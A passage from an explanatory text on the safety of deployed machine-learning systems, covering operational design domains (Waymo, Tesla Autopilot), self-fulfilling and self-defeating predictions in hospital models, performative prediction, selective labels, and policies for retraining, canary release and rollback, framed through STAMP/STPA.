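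The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, much as Ariane 5's two reference units failed together. But a fleet can share information, so the first car to make a mistake could warn the rest. Waymo's June changes included identifying planned closures better in advance and giving more remote help to cars that had entered one.

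The cars had to recognise a closed lane whether Waymo regarded it as outside their ODD or as an ordinary hazard inside it. The November withdrawal replaced a condition they could not reliably recognise, a closed freeway lane, with one they can look up on a map, a freeway. That boundary is much easier to enforce, but it rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no closure.

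A system can also stop recognizing a condition partway through an event. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember that the officer was still there. In STAMP's terms, the car's process model has to retain a condition that the car can no longer see for as long as the condition is likely to last.

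### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's cars could have checked whether Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was being used on the roads it was intended for, but the software left drivers to respect that limit. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane, was for attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere. The cars had maps and satellite positioning, so telling a freeway from an ordinary road was much easier than recognising cones at night.

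The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended in 2017 that manufacturers limit Level 2 driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla answered that operational design limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them.

NHTSA began an inquiry in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add alerts and checks, some for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024 and reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them.

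The 13 crashes do not measure the harm from driving outside the ODD, because some of the misuse was inattention on the kind of road Autopilot was designed for. But the inquiry does show the weakness of relying on drivers to enforce the ODD. They became the controllers responsible for its boundary, and their model of where Autopilot works comes largely from experience. A hundred uneventful trips on ordinary roads outside the ODD are likely to shape that model more than a sentence in a manual.

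### When the ODD goes out of date

An ODD is a set of assumptions about the world, so it can become stale even if the system never changes. Companies also extend ODDs on purpose. In 2018 California let Waymo test cars without a safety driver on city streets, rural roads and highways with limits up to 65 mph (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). By November 2025 Waymo's permitted area covered the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). The permit allows Waymo to operate in all these places, but evidence from San Francisco's streets may not hold in every new town.

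Maps go out of date when roads change. If a state raises a freeway's limit from 65 to 70 mph, the imaginary taxi is no longer allowed on it, but it will keep using the road until somebody updates the map. In one of Negri's scenarios, the robot plans a path into a restricted zone because its map is old. The sensors work and the rule is sound, but a check that relies on the old map still gives the wrong answer.

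Rules can change much faster than maps. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a power for emergency officials to order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The permitted area now depends partly on messages received while driving, so a car that loses its data connection can no longer keep track of where it is allowed to drive. This is a good reason to include the connection among the ODD's conditions, as the imaginary taxi's ODD does.

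New things can also appear in a system's environment while the wording of its ODD stays the same. An ODD that allows "cyclists" may date from before electric scooters became common. The National Academies call such settings *open worlds*, where a system will meet new kinds of vehicles or objects even inside its domain. They conclude that somebody has to keep collecting data on them, retrain the perception software, and adjust how the car plans its route around them. Like Leveson's other assumptions, the ODD needs an owner and a review date.

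### Beyond roads

Engineers usually declare an operational design domain (ODD) and then test it. *RL-STPA* instead tests a learned policy first and turns the results into *operational safety bounds*, the range of conditions in which the policy performed safely. These bounds then inform where people may use the policy and what a monitor should watch. This closes the gap between declared and covered conditions, at least in simulation, although *RL-STPA* says it cannot offer formal guarantees.

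It does not ensure that a system can recognise the conditions declared for it. The paper's simulated drone should fly only in wind of up to 4.5 metres a second, but its listed sensors are lidar, satellite positioning and a motion sensor, with no wind gauge. The drone would have to work out the wind from its own movements, or an operator would have to measure it at the launch pad, where it may differ from the wind in the forest.

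Medicine has an older version of this idea in a device's *intended use*, which states what the device is for and, usually, which patients it suits. Regulators judge the evidence against that statement. US law still lets doctors use an approved device in other ways, as heart specialists do when they give children pacemakers tested only on adults. Intended use therefore limits what a manufacturer may claim more than how doctors use the device, unless the device itself enforces the limit, for example by not producing scores for patients under 18.

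A statement of intended use is also too coarse to show where a learned model stops being valid. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that are trained on patients at a university hospital and then used where the patient mix is very different, such as at a hospital serving military veterans or people from rural areas. An intended use of "adults with a suspected chest infection" would cover both hospitals. The software could not find the problem by checking patients one at a time, because each might be of a kind included in the training data. The difference is in how common each kind is, which only a count over weeks or months would show.

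Operating conditions are even harder to state and enforce for general-purpose language models. Roads have a limited set of features, which ISO can arrange under three headings, but people can type almost anything into a chatbot. Developers' usage policies mostly list forbidden purposes, such as fraud, and a model may be unreliable even for permitted ones. No one has an equivalent of the map for checking whether a request falls within the conditions the model's tests covered.

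J3016 attaches an operational design domain (ODD) to a feature, not to a whole car. Stating conditions for each use of a learned model, rather than for the model as a whole, similarly makes the problem more manageable. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters could declare that the letters must be in English, concern adults, run to no more than five pages and come from its own records system, and that a clinician must read every summary. Ordinary software outside the model can check the first four conditions before passing a letter to the model, and can withhold the summary until a clinician has signed it.

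Such checks do not cover a letter's content, so a letter about a new treatment could meet all of the conditions and still be unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies doubt that a network can reliably flag such cases itself, because it learns only the features that its training task required and may miss inputs that are new in other respects. The clinician's reading is then the only check on the content, and it works only if the clinician knows the new treatment and compares the summary with the letter.

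## What if the model's own decisions change the data it is retrained on?

A clinician who acts on a model's output changes what happens to the patient. If the hospital then retrains the model on the resulting records, the new version learns from care that the old version influenced. In most of the earlier cases, drift came from outside the control loop, such as from a pandemic or a change in a building's insulation. Here the controller's own decisions cause the drift.

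### A ward alarm retrained on treated patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients a year arrive on a ward with the same worrying readings, and 30 per cent of them deteriorate if nobody intervenes. The ward alarm learned this rate from old records. It sounds when the predicted risk is above 20 per cent, so staff treat all 1,000, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent. The hospital retrains the model every year on that year's records:

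| Year | Predicted risk | Does the alarm sound? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 300 |

The records are accurate every year, but the first year's records give the risk for treated patients, and the hospital uses it as the risk for untreated patients. The feedback is contaminated, meaning that it includes the effect of the controller's own actions without marking it. The heating controller did not have this problem because its formula included the boiler's power.

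Keeping the old records does not help much. If the hospital pools them with the first year's records, the rate is 400 in 2,000, or exactly 20 per cent, and the alarm stops sounding. A year without treatment then raises the pooled rate above 20 per cent again, and the cycle continues.

The same thing can happen when a new model replaces an old one, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out. In Scotland, family doctors already see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises this as a practical problem for the fourth version of the score, because its training data reflect anything doctors did in response to the third.

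Even a hospital that never retrains its model can misread its data. In the first year the alarm predicts 300 deteriorations and 100 happen, so a detector that counts errors will report drift even if treatment prevented the other 200. Predictions that lead to successful treatment in this way are *self-defeating*. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that the models with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate. This complicates some of the evidence on model ageing. In the ward system that Kopanitsa followed, high predictions became too high after deployment, but successful alerts would produce the same pattern. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers agree much less on what to monitor in these conditions than on how to validate a model before deployment.

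### Predictions that people make come true

Other predictions are *self-fulfilling*. Balcarcel and colleagues give an illustrative case about ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts 0 per cent. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the records will contain no evidence that it could now save such patients.

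An accuracy check would not catch harm caused by the model's own decisions, and that harm might even raise the model's score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre uses a model of six-month survival and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

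Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the fast group survive that long. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC is good news, for the simple case of one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everybody alike. If the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the high-risk group, a fall in AUROC means the treatment helped and a rise means it did harm. If it used to treat everybody, the signs reverse. They also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment. In the ward example, a prediction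 of 30 per cent could stay correct only if the treatment did nothing.

People can also adjust their behaviour to a prediction about themselves. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and after each round saw what an AI had predicted they would do. The prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent.

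### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave these effects a common mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. They replace the usual fixed data distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is *stable* if it is the best possible model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

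Suppose that a group of borrowers would default 10 per cent of the time at a bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and higher payments cause more defaults:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the bank first predicts a default rate of 10 per cent, 15 per cent of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75 and then 19.4 per cent, and the predictions approach 20 per cent, where the model is stable.

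Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. Here it is 0.5, because one extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, and a small shift in the data cannot move that model far.
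- β, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull hard on the model.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared-error loss, γ and β are both 2, so the bank's distance halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

The ward alarm breaks the condition because of its threshold. Moving the prediction from 20.1 to 19.9 per cent raises the actual risk from 10 to 30 per cent, so the sensitivity has no limit. The alarm also has no stable model, since a prediction above 20 per cent produces a rate of 10 per cent and any other prediction produces a rate of 30 per cent. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that also retraining on data from earlier rounds converges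 for a broader class of problems, but no procedure can converge to a stable model here because none exists.

A stable model isn't necessarily good, even at prediction. The bank's stable model predicts a 20 per cent default rate, and its average squared error is 0.16. If the bank instead predicted no defaults and charged everybody the lowest rate, 10 per cent would default and the error would be 0.10. The stable model is right on average, but it has made its borrowers harder to predict, and twice as many of them default. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far the stable model can be from the best one, but for this bank the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining leads to the worst available model. These measures also leave out harm to people, so the ECMO model that predicts 0 per cent survival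 counts as stable and free of errors.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as *selective labels*. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows its scale in 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, and 46 per cent of the applicants scored lower, so there are no loans from which to learn about them.

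Retraining can't correct some errors if the model's own decisions prevent the necessary data from being collected. Suppose a bank lends when the predicted risk of default is below 10 per cent. If the model predicts 5 per cent for a group whose true risk is 15 per cent, the bank lends to them, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model predicts 15 per cent and the true risk is 5 per cent, the bank turns them away and gets no repayment data that would reveal the error.

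Bail decisions have the same problem. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a defendant in custody always appears in court, so the record cannot show whether that person would have appeared if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes learns only about cases that a human had already let through, a narrower group than its users think. Reweighting the observed cases fails when some kinds of people had no chance of release, because there are no observed cases of them to reweight.

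Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that rely on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. The lenient judges' releases show what happens to people whom stricter judges would have detained. This method can't provide outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge would detain, and it wouldn't help with LendingClub's applicants below 660.

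### Simulations with hospital records

Researchers have mostly studied these loops by altering old records, since hospitals rarely note which outcomes a model changed. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling loop with 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10 per cent of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they recorded the patient as having died, as if doctors had switched to palliative care. A model updated every year on the true outcomes did better than one not updated since 1997, but a model updated on the altered outcomes did worse than both. In one test the AUROC stayed level while the false positive rate kept rising. Refitting on only the latest year, which an earlier study had recommended for drift, was among the worst ways to update the model.

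This was a worst case. With a false positive rate of 20 per cent, 180 of every 900 survivors would become deaths, and the death rate would rise from 10 to 28 per cent, which a real hospital would surely notice. When the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

In their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam and colleagues found that the threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19 per cent, and that a threshold with a rate of 9 per cent gave better models in the long run. They also point out that a *silent trial*, in which a hospital runs a model without showing clinicians its predictions, cannot reveal the problem because nobody acts on the predictions.

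In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues mainly simulated the self-defeating kind, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that some correct warnings of death led doctors to save the patient, and retrained the model on the changed outcomes. When set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly clears) after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent if the hospital had already been using a kidney injury model, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths.

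In a simulation reported in the 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a patient, and only a little further, to 0.41, when 50 per cent did. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model had wrongly cleared, and that 1 per cent of those it had rightly cleared would die as a result. A model that must catch 90 per cent of deaths has to lower its threshold a long way to include such low-risk patients, so neglect may account for much of the loss.

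A study of a deployed model suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reviewed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed the clinicians, who disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and used the findings to set the assumptions of a retraining simulation. In the simulation, contamination lowered AUROC by less than 2 per cent at each retraining, but the losses added up.

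### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected records. Adam and colleagues found that removing every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing which records were wrong. In the ward example, this leaves only the old untreated patients, and the model keeps predicting 30 per cent. But the model then learns nothing new about high-risk patients, so the part of it that matters most goes out of date. Colacci and colleagues tried removing only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. On the ward, this would keep the 100 who deteriorated and drop the other 900, so the new records would show a risk of 100 per cent.

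A hospital can instead record what staff did. With treatment as an input, a model could learn that the risk is 30 per cent without it and 10 per cent with it. Vaid and colleagues conclude that recording treatment may be necessary, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems start tracking affected patients promptly. In the preprint's simulations, neither marking affected patients nor removing them fully restored performance.

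Treatment records can also mislead, because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose they recognise the sicker half of the 1,000 patients by signs that nobody records, and treat only that half. Treatment cuts those patients' risk of deterioration from 45 to 15 per cent, which is also the risk in the untreated half. The records therefore show the same rate in both groups, and the treatment appears to do nothing, although it prevents two thirds of deteriorations among the patients who receive it.

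A *randomised holdout* solves this by withholding the model's output from a few randomly chosen cases. If the hospital silences 50 of the 1,000 alarms, about 15 of those patients will deteriorate instead of 5, so ten people are harmed. The estimate of the risk without the alarm is still poor, because its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 17 to 43 per cent and includes the alarm's threshold. Silencing 200 alarms narrows the interval to 24 to 36 per cent, but 40 more patients deteriorate. This is hard to defend if the hospital already knows that the treatment works, though otherwise the holdout also tests whether the alarm does any good. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

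Holdouts are much cheaper when the model advises doing less. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers alerts that discourage doctors from ordering a blood test when the result is predictable. If doctors comply, the hospital never sees those results and cannot check the predictions. If the hospital withholds some alerts at random, doctors will order a few unnecessary tests, but the hospital can use those results to estimate the model's accuracy, correcting for how likely it was to withhold each alert. A bank could similarly lend to a few applicants it would normally reject and accept the extra defaults.

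The most ambitious remedy is to change what the model predicts. *Prediction under intervention* estimates a patient's outcome under a stated course of treatment, including none. The untreated risk on the ward is 30 per cent whether or not the alarm exists, so successful alerts no longer make the model look wrong. This approach would also help in the ECMO case, where the useful prediction is how much the treatment would improve a patient's chances. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomised trials, and that those built from ordinary records depend on strong assumptions about unrecorded differences between patients. These models can also become outdated, since a better drug or a new ECMO machine changes the effect of treatment.

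## When should a model be retrained, and when is that the wrong response?

Retraining means fitting a model again, usually to newer data. In STAMP, it is a control action, like braking an airliner, and can be unsafe in the same four ways. A bank can leave a stale fraud model in service, or retrain it on records from a broken database. It can retrain too early, before the true outcomes have arrived, or too late, long after customers have lost money. It can also end a new model's trial too soon to test it properly.

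### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, which adds 300 errors a day. Retraining costs as much as 3,000 errors once the company has added up computing, labelling, testing and staff time. If the new model restores the 5 per cent rate, it pays for itself in ten days. If the world changes again after five days and makes the new model no better than the old one, the company has avoided 1,500 errors at the cost of 3,000 and never gets the rest back. The general rule is to retrain if

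errors avoided per decision × decisions until the next change > cost of retraining, measured in errors

The terms on the left are hard to estimate. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a rise in errors measures what the old model has lost, not what a new one will recover. If the best possible model in the new conditions makes 6 per cent errors, retraining avoids 200 errors a day and takes 15 days to break even. Delay also reduces the benefit. Suppose retraining would avoid 300 errors a day, but the next change comes 12 days after the first. If collecting labels, training and testing take four days, the new model works for only eight days and avoids 2,400 errors.

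Companies choose when to retrain in roughly three ways. Some retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every month. Others retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm or errors rise. Others use a cost-aware policy, which applies something like the rule above and requires guessing when the next change will come.

### Schedules and alarms

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) used 3,933 simulated runs to compare retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining when an alarm went off. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. A new model took effect only after a delay, during which the old one kept working and no other retraining could start. The schedule spaced its retrainings evenly over the run. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other used the ADWIN detector. Dasari tested the policies on an artificial stream of 10,000 cases and on real records of network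 traffic and LendingClub loans, and added changes to all three datasets.

The table gives the average accuracy after the change on the artificial stream, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Two states alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

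The schedule clearly outperformed the alarms except when the old conditions kept returning, and there the alarms' lead was too small to be statistically reliable. The alarms lost mainly because they used their retraining budgets badly. With the shortest delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings in response to random noise before the change and none after it. ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30 per cent of its budget when the change was gradual.

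The set-up somewhat favoured the schedule. The change on the artificial stream began halfway through, so a schedule always had about half its budget left. A company whose data stay stable for three years would waste most of its retraining runs on a monthly schedule. The threshold was also only about three points above the model's normal error rate, and a better-chosen one might have done well. But Dasari had tuned it beforehand, and in an early test with a budget of five, the same threshold used its whole budget before the change on two streams and after the change on a third.

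Delay can cancel scheduled retrainings without anyone noticing. If training and release take 520 cases and a new model is due every 500, every second retraining is skipped because the previous one is still in progress, so only about 10 of 20 budgeted retrainings happen. But after a sudden change, the longest of the three main delays raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, because it blocked many of the early false alarms. Testing this policy only on a slow system would have hidden how badly it was set.

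All these differences nearly vanished when the model also took a small learning step after every labelled case. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, and never fully retraining the model worked as well as any other policy. Dasari tested only a simple linear model with immediate labels, so this may not hold for a neural network or for a bank that waits months to learn whether borrowers default.

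### Retrain, alert or roll back

A company that suspects drift has choices besides retraining. Sadeghian and colleagues' method can also alert a person while the old model stays in use, or return to the previous model if a new one performs poorly. It retrains only if a detector has reported drift, enough recent cases have labels, and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If some of these conditions fail, it sends an alert.

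The tests compared the policy with six others on 13 data streams. Eight streams were public datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and forest cover, and the other five were made by adding changes or faults to such data. Of the six other policies, one never retrained, one retrained every 2,700 cases, one retrained at every ADWIN alarm, one only sent alerts, one combined ADWIN retraining with a trial of each new model, and one was cost-aware. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus its costs, with the cost of retraining measured in errors.

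The three-response method won on fewer streams than they had expected. When one retraining counted as much as one error, either the schedule or plain alarm-triggered retraining did best on every stream. When a retraining counted as more errors, the method beat both of these and never retraining, but on only four streams and only within a certain range. The range was 41 to 1,013 errors per retraining on one stream and 146 to 1,706 on another. Below the range it was better to retrain more often, and above it to never retrain. At the 3,000 errors of the earlier example, never retraining would have beaten the method on all four. Those streams contain between 45,000 and 581,000 cases, or roughly 5 to 58 days of work for a model that makes 10,000 decisions a day, which is little time for a retraining to prevent 3,000 errors.

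The method also needs about 6,400 cases to complete a cycle of waiting, retraining and trial when labels arrive 800 cases late. It did well on a stream of insect recordings whose sudden changes were at least 25,000 cases apart, but did worse than plain alarm-triggered retraining on most streams where conditions changed faster than a cycle. This pattern fits the break-even rule, but it comes from only seven streams, and one of the method's wins became a loss with a different type of model.

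The cost-aware policy retrained after an alarm only if the loss of accuracy, multiplied by the average number of cases between past alarms, was at least the cost of retraining. It beat the three-response method on 10 of 13 streams when retraining cost no more than ten errors. When retraining cost 1,000 errors, the policy almost stopped retraining on the two forest streams, and its accuracy there fell to 43 and 25 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to the policy's use of past alarms to estimate how long a new model would remain useful. The break-even rule also depends on that estimate more than on any other term.

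A program can also learn when to update a model, as Valli V and Ji (2026) showed in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*. They tested a learned policy on about 120,000 flights, using a model that predicts delays. The policy updated the model in 1.6 per cent of decision periods, against 9.9 per cent for a fixed schedule. It used 88 per cent less computing time for updates, and the model's F1 score was higher (0.21 against 0.17). But the model was hardly better than guessing under any policy. Predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 score of about 0.3, since 17.5 per cent of flights were late. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about when to update a model that works.

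### Releasing a new model in stages

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first and return to the old one if it does worse. Engineers call this a *canary* release, after the birds that warned miners of gas. In the method that Sadeghian and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. One case in five goes to the new model until 300 of those cases have labels. The old model also makes predictions for them, for comparison.
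2. The new model handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the old one keeps predicting in the background.
3. The new model stays only if it has won clearly enough on the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

In the last step, the method divides the difference in wins by the square root of total wins and keeps the new model if the result is at least 1. If the new model alone was right 60 times and the old one alone 45 times, the result is 15/√105, or about 1.5, and the new model stays. With counts of 55 and 50, the result is about 0.5 and the old model returns. The method also restores the old model during the trial if the new one falls behind by more than a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or starts receiving broken data.

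When each retraining counted as one error, removing the trial, and with it any chance of rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams and lowered it on one. On the original forest data, the version without a trial retrained 99 times instead of 61 and scored about 14,200 points more over 581,000 cases. The trial had rejected many new models that would have been improvements. It did not reliably prevent bad periods either. Adding a trial to plain alarm-triggered retraining reduced the worst drop in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams.

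These scores count every error equally, which suits predictions of flight delays better than predictions about hospital patients. If one bad release could harm patients, a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy so that a faulty model reaches one patient in five instead of all of them. The trial still gives limited protection, because with a margin of three points, a new model that is truly three points worse has about an even chance of passing the first stage. A hazard that affects one case in 5,000 has only about a 16 per cent chance of appearing among 900 labelled trial cases.

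Rolling back a retrained model restores the old parameters, but the drift that prompted the retraining is still there. The rest of the system also has to be changed back to fit the old model. For example, if a hospital lowered its alarm threshold to suit the new model, it has to restore the old threshold at the same time. Sometimes neither version is good enough, and the right response may be to switch the model off and leave the decision to clinicians, as Michigan did.

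How long to wait before retraining again depends on why the rollback happened. After a data fault, the tested method blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look clean. After a poor trial, it waits for a fixed period but allows earlier retraining if accuracy collapses. The researchers tested the method on a stream in which a real change followed soon after a data fault. In all 30 runs, a fixed wait of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the change arrived, and accuracy over the stream was 62 per cent. Waiting for clean data left the method free to retrain in every run, and accuracy was 67 per cent. The researchers designed this stream after an earlier one had shown no difference, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

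### When new data make a worse model

Retraining after a data fault can teach a model the fault, as it would at the music streaming service whose database join had failed. Sadeghian and colleagues tested this danger with flight records in which some values changed units and others went missing. The policies that kept retraining beat the researchers' three-response method by 18,000 to 26,000 points over 539,000 cases. But the fault lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned the faulty records never received correct ones again. Part of the gap also came from the method's smaller training samples, so the result does not show that retraining on bad data is safe. Before retraining, a company should find out whether anyone will fix the fault.

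A new model can also have too few labels to learn from. If 2 per cent of patients on a ward deteriorate, 1,000 labelled records contain 20 cases. If 16 of them had a fast pulse, the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 62 to 98 per cent. The earliest labels may also mislead. Suppose a bank retrains on last month's payments when it has confirmed only half of the frauds. If it counts the other half as genuine payments, the new model learns half the true fraud rate.

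A model fitted to a short-lived shock has a short useful life. If the shock lasts less than the time needed to recover the cost of retraining, waiting is better under the break-even rule, although people may have to take over the riskiest decisions in the meantime. Keeping the old model also helps, because it may suit conditions when they return to what they were, as the disease model in Thailand did in 2022.

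A model retrained only on recent data may lose what it learned about rare hazards. Suppose one patient in 5,000 has a dangerous reaction to a common drug, and the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. Ten years of records would contain about 20 such reactions, but the latest year would contain two on average, with a 14 per cent chance of none. A test on the same year's patients would hardly show the loss, since missing two cases in 10,000 changes the accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The hospital can guard against this by adding old reactions to every new training set and keeping others as a fixed test set. Dasari found a milder version of the problem on the loan data, where a model updated only in small steps was 71.5 per cent accurate, against 70.2 per cent for one that also had scheduled full retrainings, because each full retraining on a small recent sample discarded some of what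 the model had learned.

Retraining is sometimes unnecessary because the old model still works. Dasari rejected a dataset of 590,000 card transactions because 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted but the model's performance had not consistently fallen. Fraud was also so rare that the errors fluctuated widely, and the drift detector ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. When a model's own decisions have shaped the records, retraining on them can carry the effects of those decisions into the next version.

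### A new model is a new controller

Retraining changes the relations a controller uses to interpret every reading and, in a neural network, the rule for choosing actions. The retrained network may respond differently to any input, so the evidence that the old one was safe no longer applies. By STAMP's logic it is a new controller, even if it has the same name, screen and users. A new thermostat reading, by contrast, doesn't require a new safety analysis, because it only updates a state variable, as the designers intended.

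According to Leveson, accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings. Companies have *management of change* procedures that require someone to examine a planned change for new risks before it goes ahead. She says companies too often skip these procedures or carry them out carelessly. Shell did not follow its own procedures effectively when the catalyst at Moerdijk changed. She recommends starting with the assumptions recorded in the hazard analysis and checking each change against them.

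Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios for changing AI systems, including updates that outpace existing safeguards. A retrained ward alarm might catch more cases but sound 250 times per 1,000 patients instead of 170. If the ward has the same number of nurses, they will take longer to reach each patient. The new model could pass every accuracy test and still make the ward less safe, because the ward was staffed for the old number of alarms.

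A literal requirement to redo the hazard analysis after every update would be unworkable. Dasari's most dependable models changed their parameters after every case, so a system making 10,000 decisions a day would need 10,000 analyses a day. Even for occasional updates, the requirement could do harm. In the earlier example, retraining is worthwhile once it has prevented 3,000 errors, which takes 10 days. If a full reanalysis raised that threshold to 9,000 errors, it would take 30 days. The company would then retrain less often and use stale models for longer.

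Much of an STPA analysis does not depend on the parameters, however. The losses that a hospital wants to prevent stay the same after a routine retraining, and so does the description of what makes an alarm unsafe. What the hospital has to revisit depends on the kind of change:

| Change to the ward alarm | What the hospital has to revisit |
|---|---|
| A new pulse reading arrives | Nothing |
| Developers retrain the model on newer records with the same inputs | The recorded assumptions, release tests, alarm threshold and expected number of alarms |
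| A laboratory test becomes an input | All of the above, and what happens if the test result is late, missing or wrong |
| The hospital lets the alarm order blood tests itself | The control structure and all unsafe control actions, because the alarm has become a controller |

Leveson's recorded assumptions make the second row practical, since checking six or twenty of them takes far less work than a new analysis. But people could put a change in the wrong row. A new catalyst in the same reactor, for example, must have looked like a routine replacement.

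For a model that updates itself constantly, analysts can treat the updating procedure as a controller and examine that instead of each new version. Its unsafe actions include releasing an update learned from broken sensors and failing to release a needed one. Engineers can also place limits outside the model. An artificial pancreas could use ordinary software to cap the hourly insulin dose, and the cap would hold however the learned policy changed. It would prevent a massive overdose, but not a dose below the cap that is still too high or too low for the patient.

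### What regulators allow

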